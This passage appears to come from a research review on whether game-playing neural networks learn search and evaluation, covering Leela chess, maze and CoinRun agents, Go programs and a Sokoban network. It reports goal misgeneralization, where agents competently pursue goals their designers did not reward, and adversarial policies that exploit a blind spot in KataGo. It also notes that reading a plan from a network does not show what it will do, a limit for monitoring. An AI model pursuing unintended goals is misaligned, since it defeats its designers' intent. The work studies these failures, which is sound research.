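But the probability of the checkmating move also depended on White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability to 91.7%, and suppressing the feature that registers the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower probability to features about defence, including one that seems to register whether White's queen is protected. A player that scored checkmate as the best possible outcome would not need this information, since checkmate ends the game. At least in this one position, which the network got wrong, the move's probability looks like a sum of many considerations, some of which no longer matter once the move is played.

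*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of whatever rating the user sets. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the work of the attention heads towards later layers for every kind of move, including quiet moves and blunders. The shift was largest, at 0.88 of a layer, for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. If stronger play came mainly from looking further ahead, one might expect a larger shift for longer combinations, but the shift was no larger for a checkmate in three moves than for a checkmate in one. It varied instead with what the move does on the board. Maia-3 learned to copy people, so the result may not apply to Leela, but it is a reason not to equate skill or depth in the network with depth of look-ahead.

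### Right moves that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at failures. They used a technique called the *logit lens* to find out which move Leela would play after a given layer. It switches off everything that the later layers add and feeds the result to the policy head. In tournaments between these shortened networks, the chess rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1,082 by layer 10, and then to 2,268 for the complete network.

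The network's preferred move changes across layers. In one puzzle, it first favours queen moves, then captures, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves were on the board, so Leela could finish these combinations even though it did not choose the first move.

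In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the winning line sacrifices material, and in 45.6% it ends in checkmate. The winning first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of these puzzles Leela plays a quiet move instead. Leela networks of other sizes show the same kind of forgetting.

A failure of look-ahead could explain this, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker results. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. A probe predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

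These results show that look-ahead was active, but the right move could have taken the lead for another reason. Most of the solutions are checks or captures, so a crude rule that favours such moves might sometimes rank the right one first. Sandmann and colleagues therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still led just before the last layer. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of them when they cut the link in L12H12, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other links in that head. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. At least some of the forgotten solutions therefore depend on look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because the information can also take other routes.

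In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, then drops from first place in that layer's feed-forward part.

### A learned preference for safe play

The quiet replacements suggested that Leela's later layers favour safety. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with the hand-written scoring terms of an old version of Stockfish, which rate things like king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the layer's preferred moves would change a term on average:

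Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m).

Here π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and Δc(m) is the change m causes in the term. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 0.5 and 30% to a move that reduces it by 0.3. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.26. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

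To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues steered against it. They used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to find the direction in the activations that most affects how much the final policy does to reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed every square's activations the opposite way after layer 13. This raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that Leela had failed and failed 129 that Leela had solved. It also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to tune the steering. Steering in random directions helped much less.

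This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the wrong choices. The steering may do more than uncover solutions that the network had already found, because it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the right move had never ranked first in any layer. A general push towards aggression will do well on puzzles, where the answer is often a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety terms simply represented types of move, such as captures or checks. Terms that tracked move types more closely tended to steer better, but the term for the opponent's threats worked better than this correlation could explain.

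The training objective did not favor the quiet moves either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play the solution. On solved puzzles, the last layer usually brings the policy closer to the search result than the layer before it, but on forgotten puzzles it usually moves the policy further away. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where it works well, and leads to the wrong move in rare positions.

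### When evaluation and choice come apart

Leela's value head seems more accurate than its policy head on the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, it gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move Leela plays. But to get these estimates, someone has to play each move on the board and run the network again on the resulting position. The estimates therefore don't show that the network detects the win in the original position and plays another move anyway.

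When the network is given only the puzzle position, its value head roughly agrees with its policy head. It puts the chance of winning at 21.6% on average, below the chances of a draw (42.1%) and a loss (36.3%). After the correct move is played, the average chance of winning rises to 75.6%.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure with a basic property of value functions. The value of a position, for a player with policy π, is the average value of the positions that its own moves lead to:

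V(s) = Σ π(m|s) · V(s after m).

A winning move adds little to this average if the player is unlikely to play it. For the forgotten puzzles, the researchers used Stockfish to sort the legal moves by quality, then calculated how much each group adds to the chance of winning.

| Kind of move | Probability that Leela plays it | Chance of winning afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | 16.9% | 75.7% | 12.8% |
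| Another winning move | 0.7% | 47.0% | 0.3% |
| Slightly better for the player | 8.4% | 36.4% | 3.1% |
| About equal | 28.3% | 15.3% | 4.3% |
| Slightly worse for the player | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Losing | 27.0% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| All moves | 100% | | 23.0% |

The total of 23.0% is close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. So the value head predicts how the game will go for a player like Leela's own policy, including the likely mistake, rather than how good the position is for a perfect player. Its output is low here because such a player will probably not win, even though a win is available.

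The search program connects evaluation to choice. When the engine is limited to one position, it solves none of the forgotten puzzles, because it plays the policy head's move. It solves 53.7% with 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. The network's weights are the same throughout. The search adds the step of trying moves, collecting the value head's scores and using them to choose a move. The complete engine therefore has a value ordering over positions and acts on it. The network by itself can score any position it receives, but its policy head does not use those scores, so they do not make the network an internal evaluator. In the DeepMind system, evaluation and choice cannot diverge, because its rule is to play the move the network rates highest.

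The forgotten puzzles also indicate that a network can represent the moves of a winning plan without representing that the plan wins. In these positions, Leela represents later moves of the winning line, and they affect its output, yet neither head's output reflects a won position. Perhaps the middle layers do represent that the position is won, and this information disappears along with the right move. Reading the value head layer by layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did with the policy head, would help to settle this. Finding a correct plan inside a network therefore does not establish what it will do, which is a practical difficulty for people who monitor AI systems.

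Leela's preference for safety has two possible explanations. Leela may have a stored habit of playing quiet moves, which outweighs the line found by look-ahead. Or it may score the position that a sacrifice leads to and penalise the danger to its own king too heavily, which would involve an evaluator, though a badly adjusted one. Steering against safety should bring back the sacrifices in either case, so the 71.7% result does not favour either explanation.

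Changing the value of an outcome could distinguish a player that scores outcomes from one that plays quietly out of habit. If a draw counted as a loss, more sacrifices in drawn positions would be worth the risk to the first player, while the second would keep playing quietly until it was retrained. Leela's input describes the pieces, recent positions, castling rights and a few other facts about the game, but not the value of a draw. The experiment would need a network that receives this value as an input, and a setting for it that was not used in training.

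## Interventions in maze and Go networks

In a maze, researchers can move the reward and watch whether the agent follows it, whereas it is hard to change the value a chess network assigns to a draw. They can also edit the network's internal representation of where the reward is. These edits redirect maze agents, but they seem to change where the agent looks for its goal, and nobody has found a score inside these networks that measures how good the goal is. Go networks do score positions, but some of their scores are badly wrong.

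### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on simple video games. In one game, a mouse runs through a different maze each time to reach cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that outside its training conditions, the agent remains competent but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

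How often this happens depends on how much the cheese's position varied during training. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, one for each size of corner region in which the cheese could appear, from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested these networks in mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 networks did not pursue cheese well away from the corner. The 5 × 5 network reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 mazes. In the rest, it went to the corner or stopped somewhere else.

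In another game, CoinRun, the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They also used the network's value head to check what it had learned to value. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

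They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though its value estimate peaked just before it. An agent that chose by this estimate would have stopped there or turned back, so the estimate did not determine the agent's moves, as in Leela's chess network. The value head had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

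Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent that fails in this way is still pursuing a goal. They calculate how likely the agent's path is, averaged over agents with many different possible reward functions, and compare this with the average over many fixed rules that turn what the agent sees into a move. If the first average is higher, the path counts as goal-directed. In a 20 × 20 grid, a simulated walker that always took the shortest route to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for one that moved at random until it hit a memorized path.

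But the fixed rules in this comparison depend only on the type of square directly ahead. The candidates did not include a table that stores a direction for every square, which would reproduce the walk to the old position exactly. The test can therefore distinguish competent behaviour from aimless behaviour, but not a network that ranks places from one that follows a stored policy. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

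When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent ignored it far less often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective instead. Standard training maximizes the average reward. If only 1% of levels separate the coin from the wall, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most about 1% of that average, so training does little to correct it. *Regret* is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, and it is large on those few levels. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that nearly maximizes average reward, but not training that nearly minimizes the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than randomizing the levels, although they did not always find a policy that minimizes the worst expected regret.

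### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues then looked inside the 5 × 5 network. It receives the maze as a picture and processes it with 15 *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. The activations therefore form grids, called *channels*, that match the layout of the picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high activations where the cheese is.

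To test whether the network uses these channels, researchers replaced their activations with those from other mazes and checked whether the agent's most probable move changed at the square where the two routes split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's position.

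A comparison over every open square gave a weaker result. Replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese positions were random and 0.88% when they matched. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The gap may be so small because on most squares the agent does not have to choose between the cheese and the corner.

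Mini and colleagues also wrote a false location into the network. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, leaving the other 32,767 in that layer alone, and the mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. To measure how far such edits reach, they took the probabilities of the moves on the direct path from the start to a target square and calculated their geometric mean:

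P = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps. Averaged over all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, P was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are lower than they look, because the probabilities multiply. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking directly to a square ten steps away is only 2.6%.

The edits worked best for targets near the path from the bottom left corner, where the mouse starts, to the top right. They were less effective for targets farther from this path, but still made the mouse more likely to reach them. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

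### A ranking of places, or several pulls

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Three distances predict whether the mouse will go for the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it will. Two of them, the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it, are measured from the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The third is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

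This could mean that the network ranks places, weighing the cheese and the corner by their worth and distance, like the agent in the corridor with two exits. Or the cheese and the corner might each influence the mouse's next move without the network scoring the outcome of reaching either one. The formula that fits the mouse's choices is compatible with both explanations because it only predicts which one the mouse goes to.

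Some details fit pulls better than a comparison of destinations. If the network compared the cheese and the corner by distance, both distances should affect the mouse's choice. But on its own, the distance to the corner from the point where the routes split predicted that choice no better than always guessing cheese. The mouse may just tend to head up and to the right unless the cheese is close enough to draw it away.

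Steering experiments suggest the same thing. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. Adding it had no effect, although it should have made the cheese more attractive if the difference included the cheese's value. A value score already at its maximum could also produce this result, but it is simpler to suppose that the activations record whether cheese is present and where.

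Mini and colleagues attach some importance to the straight-line distance to the cheese. The best route depends only on the number of steps, so if straight-line distance influences the network, that would suggest that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this influence is thin, because leaving straight-line distance out lowers predictive accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the distance had no weight in three of the 12 other networks they analysed.

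Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game that rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use, much as the language model in the grid world did. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key symbols in the on-screen inventory, which only display the keys it already has. This is easier to explain if the agent is attracted to anything that looks like a key than if it predicts what collecting those symbols would bring.

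However, the pulls can't simply push the mouse towards a feature, or it would get stuck in dead ends. Nobody has traced how the maze network turns a location into a route around walls. It could do so partly by computing a number for each square, such as the steps remaining to the cheese. Such numbers would rank squares by their distance from a given goal, but the choice between cheese and corner could still depend on pulls.

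### Maps in maze-solving transformers

Researchers have traced more of the computation in small transformers that receive mazes as text. The text lists every pair of connected squares in random order, then gives the start and the target, and the network has to write out the path between them. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes could reconstruct most of a maze's walls from the activations at the single token just before the path begins. Some attention heads also attend mainly to squares connected to the current one, which could help the network pick a legal next step.

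Ivanitskiy and colleagues' best network gave exactly the right path in 82.4% of new 6 × 6 mazes with forks. It reached the target in 99.2% but obeyed the walls in only 84.0%, so when it failed, it usually passed through a wall and still reached the target. The researchers did not edit the map, so their results do not show that the network uses it.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, edited the internal representation of the maze in two larger networks called Stan and Terry. In the first layer, several attention heads gather information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features that represent these connections. In Terry, each connection has its own feature. Stan also uses a general feature active at every semicolon.

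When Spies and colleagues switched on the feature for a connection that did not exist, Terry could output a path through the wall. Adding connections worked more reliably than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, because Stan already fails when the text lists more connections than it was trained on. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection if the researchers added it to the activations instead of the text.

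The map therefore affects the path, at least in these two networks, but neither paper reports a score for squares or paths. The task hardly required one. The mazes used by Spies and colleagues have no loops, so only one path joins any two squares and there are no alternative routes to compare. A network can find that path by working back from the target or closing off dead ends. Mazes with several routes of different lengths would be a better test of whether networks learn scores.

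### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Its network has 40 blocks of layers, 256 channels, a policy head and a value head.

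The weights of the value head show where the network stores its evaluation. The value head first merges all 256 channels into a single 19 × 19 grid. High activations count in favour of the player to move on some points and against that player on others, in two checkerboard patterns offset by one column, which nobody had predicted. These weights show what the value head uses, but they do not show that the evaluation affects the policy head, which draws most strongly on channels that already look like a map of good moves.

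The best-studied choice in this network concerns the *ladder*, a sequence in which the attacker repeatedly leaves a group with one empty neighbouring point and the defender extends the group to escape. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. If another of the defender's stones is in the way, the group escapes and the attacker has a bad position. The attacker therefore needs to know before starting how the ladder will end, which can be dozens of moves later.

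Researchers tested Leela Zero on 50 pairs of boards, with and without such a blocking stone. The typical probability of continuing the ladder was 39.7% without the stone and 3.4% with it. The researchers then copied activations from the run with the stone into the run without it, a method called activation patching. Copying channel 118 alone in the first five layers reproduced 79.9% of the difference in log probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7%.

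When the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that no ladder existed, channel 118 barely changed, although the policy changed completely. This suggests that the network recognizes how a ladder will end rather than playing it out, since playing it out should make the channel depend on there being a ladder. The channel seems to register a defending stone further along the diagonal, and later layers combine this with whatever shows that a ladder has started.

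Other findings also suggest recognition. The network is much less accurate on ladders that are longer or shorter than those in the main test, perhaps because players rarely play ladders out in real games. It also has a separate early channel for each of the four diagonal directions, whereas a general procedure would need only one. However, information can spread by at most two points per layer, so the network has to pass information about the blocking stone across the board step by step. This is a kind of procedure, similar to a player looking along the diagonal, but it does not involve imagining a sequence of moves or comparing results.

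The only obstacle on these boards was a single stone, the simplest kind, and real obstacles can be far more complicated. Even so, the ladder is a reason for caution when inferring look-ahead, because a network's move can depend correctly on something that will happen dozens of moves later without the network representing any of the moves in between.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines its network with a search, so it acts on a value ordering over positions, as Leela's full chess engine does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. This opponent won 97.3% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits to positions per move, enough to play much better than any human. It still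 won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would normally make his defeat certain.

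Other programs have the same weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of game records, reports that the opponent trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either.

Search doesn't repair the error, because it scores the positions it reaches using the value head, a learned shortcut that fails here. More search helps somewhat, since it is more likely to reach the capture itself. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two boards that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels.

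A group of stones is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, the network might pass a partial count of eyes from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the count could go all the way around and include the same eye twice, making a doomed group look safe.

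The developer linked this to convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by training a professional-level Go program built on a *vision transformer*, which can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. That program was also vulnerable. Tseng, McLean and colleagues suspect the self-play training instead, because a program that plays only opponents of equal strength may never face one that exploits a ring.

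Tseng and colleagues also tested two defences based on extra training. KataGo's developers had been starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions since December 2022. In another version, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. By June 2024, newly trained attackers had beaten every defence:

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
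| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Each defended program learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, but lost to attackers that made the ring larger or placed different stones inside it. Human players find these variations no harder to handle.

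## A Sokoban network read from its weights

The work on maze networks leaves open how a network finds its way around walls. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this process in a Sokoban-playing network down to the weights, including those that extend a route from one square to the next and those that determine which of two routes the agent takes. The study concludes that the network has learned something like a value function, separate from its value head. But some of its experiments fit a simpler description, in which the network extends routes in parallel and the agent follows the one that connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues presented a later version of the study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, at a conference in 2026.

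### A puzzle in which mistakes are permanent

Each level in these studies has four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, with walls around and inside it. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. To push a box away from a wall, the agent would have to stand inside the wall. A box against a wall can therefore only slide along it, and a box in a corner can't move at all.

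In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network on Sokoban. The best-studied version has three convolutional layers and runs through all three layers three times before each move, with each run called a *tick*. Because the layers are recurrent, the network can keep working on a plan across ticks and moves. The training was *model-free*, meaning the network learned only from rewards and had no simulator in which to try out moves. In the copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

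Guez and colleagues judged planning by the agent's behavior rather than by what happens inside the network. They tested whether it could cope with new levels, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, their DRC network solved 99% of new levels, while networks with a built-in structure for planning, such as a tree of future moves, solved between 56% and 84%. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%.

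The agent can't have memorized these levels, but it might still rely on good general heuristics. A deep network with no recurrence or planning structure solved 96% of the same levels, so most of them may not require much planning.

### Extra time, and a habit of taking it

Guez and colleagues also made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation on the same board. The network then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy and found that six extra steps improved performance by 4.7%, but that performance declined slightly beyond 16.

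The extra time mostly prevents hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, which could block the other boxes. Such gains need not come from search. As slight evidence against search, the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in each level did not correlate with the amount of extra time that helped the network.

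The agent also takes extra time without being made to. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. When the researchers trained new copies with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the copies replaced much of their circling with standing still, and the total time they spent on the two hardly changed.

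The agent tends to pace when its plan is unfinished. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to read the plan from the network and scored how well it matched what the agent later did. The score was 51 out of 100 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at matching timesteps outside cycles. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 otherwise. The network may evaluate its plan and wait if the plan is inadequate. Alternatively, a route with a gap may not yet produce a push, so the agent wanders until the gap closes.

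*Pacing outside the box*, a post announcing the copy's public release, already called the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for options that score high on an internal objective. The evidence at that point was mostly behavioural.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues trained another copy of the DRC and probed it for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can be "never". Nobody can know these facts for certain until the level is over, so a probe that reads them from the current activations is reading something like an intention.

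Each probe used only the 32 activations that one layer holds for the square in question, yet predicted both facts far better than probes that received the raw board. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gives the network 15 extra ticks, and over those ticks the arrows matched the agent's later moves more and more closely. They also tested copies of the network saved during the first part of training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could predict the two facts well.

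To test whether the network uses these arrows, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for a turn towards the long route at the point where that route begins. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

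| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits changed whole routes, and probe readings taken a few steps later showed a new plan along the long route, so the network has a plan and acts on it. The edits do not show that the network scored the two routes. Marking the short route as "never" deletes it instead of making it less attractive, so an agent that follows whatever route it has would take the long one, just as an agent that compares routes would.

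Bush and colleagues relied on examples for signs that the network evaluates its plans. In some levels, the arrows first trace a direct route that turns out to be blocked, then a longer one that works. In others, the network changes which box goes to which target. These revisions seem to come from judging plans, but the probes show only the revised plan, not the reason for the revision.

### How a route grows

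Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the reason in the network's weights. Each of the DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and 59 of the 96 carry the plan. The researchers call these *path channels*. For example, a high activation in a "box down" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it down. A row of such squares makes a route. Erasing what the path channels had stored did far more damage than erasing what the other 37 had stored. The researchers could not interpret 21 of those 37, and the rest hold information such as the positions of targets and the agent's next move.

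Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps away. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push, which moves to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over.

The weights that read the board start a plan by placing short pieces of route next to boxes and targets. Other weights then lengthen these pieces in both directions. If "right" is active on a square, they activate "right" on the square to its right, where the box would arrive, which extends the route forward from the box. They also activate "right" on the square to its left, from which a box could have come, which extends the route backward from the target. A weaker set of weights produces turns by passing activation from one direction to another. Because these weights are weaker,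 routes tend to run straight until something stops them. Walls and targets add negative activation, which keeps a route from running past them.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare these weights to a transition model, the part of a planning program that stores where each action leads. The comparison is reasonable because the weights encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. They also trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and found the same kinds of channels and extension weights in all of them.

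### Finding a path with nothing to rank

A network can find a path to a goal by extending routes without ranking anything. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, using a six-layer transformer that finds paths in trees. Each tree has 16 points, called nodes, and every node except the root has one parent. The network reads all the connections in shuffled order, along with a goal at the end of a branch, and outputs the path from the root to the goal. It was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

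The network works backward from the goal. Its first layer labels each node with its parent, and each later layer looks up the parent of the node it has reached, so the network climbs one level per layer. It can climb five levels before writing the next node. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues took two trees with the same node at a given height above the goal. They replaced the output of the layer responsible for that node in one tree with its output in the other. If the layer records only which node it has reached, the swap should do no harm. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept almost all of its performance.

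For longer paths, which need more than five lookups, the network also builds several pieces of the path in parallel at otherwise unused positions in the text, and joins pieces that overlap. If that fails too, it favours next nodes that have branches of their own over dead ends. This rule ranks some options above others, but the ranking is an informed guess about where the path continues.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a maze network that the same line of research examined before turning to Sokoban. This network uses an even simpler method than the Sokoban network, filling in dead ends until only the path is left. Only one path connects any two points in a tree-shaped maze, so the network never has to compare paths. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited.

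Sokoban levels often have several routes from a box to a target, so the DRC needs a way to abandon a bad route and choose another. If it has learned to evaluate anything, the evaluation should be in the mechanism that makes this choice.

### Abandoning a blocked route

Taufeeque and colleagues describe how the network replaces a blocked route in a 20 × 20 level. The route grows backward from the target and reaches a junction, where it can continue straight up or turn. The weights for going straight are stronger, so the route continues up. It hits a wall, turns right and hits another wall. The second wall produces a strong negative activation, and the same weights that lengthened the route carry this activation back along it. At the junction, the upward direction weakens until the turn replaces it. The new branch then meets the route growing from the box.

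When the researchers changed the sign of the negative activations near the second wall, the network kept the blocked route in its plan, running straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 other levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. A lower figure is expected for short-term channels because they also receive negative activation for other reasons, including competition between directions.

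Information about the end of a route therefore reaches its beginning in time to change the decision there. A chess program similarly scores a position many moves ahead and uses the score to choose its next move. But that score can take many values, whereas the wall's effect here is closer to a signal that the route is impossible.

### One level with two equal routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, either down and then right or right and then down. They wanted to see how the network chooses between routes that both work.

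1. By the second tick of the first step, pieces of both routes are visible. "Down" and "right" have similar activations on the box's own square.
2. Over the next few ticks, both routes grow from the box and from the target, and turn where they need to.
3. On the box's square, the two directions suppress each other. Each short-term path channel adds to its own activation and subtracts from those of the other directions.
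4. By the last tick of the second step, "down" has won, and the route that begins with "right" fades.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. A simplified calculation shows why a small lead is enough. By the end of training, a channel's connection to itself has an average weight of about 0.5, and its connections to competing directions have average weights of about −0.2. Suppose "down" stands at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and ignore all other inputs. In the next round, the two receive

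down: 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32

right: 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.25.

One route's lead over the other grows from 11% to 28%, then to 80% after another round. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, neither route suppressed the other and both stayed active. This pattern of weights appeared within the first 19 million of two billion training steps.

When two routes are equal, the agent goes down because, in this copy of the network, the "down" channel happens to reinforce itself slightly more than the "right" channel.

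### The case for a learned value function

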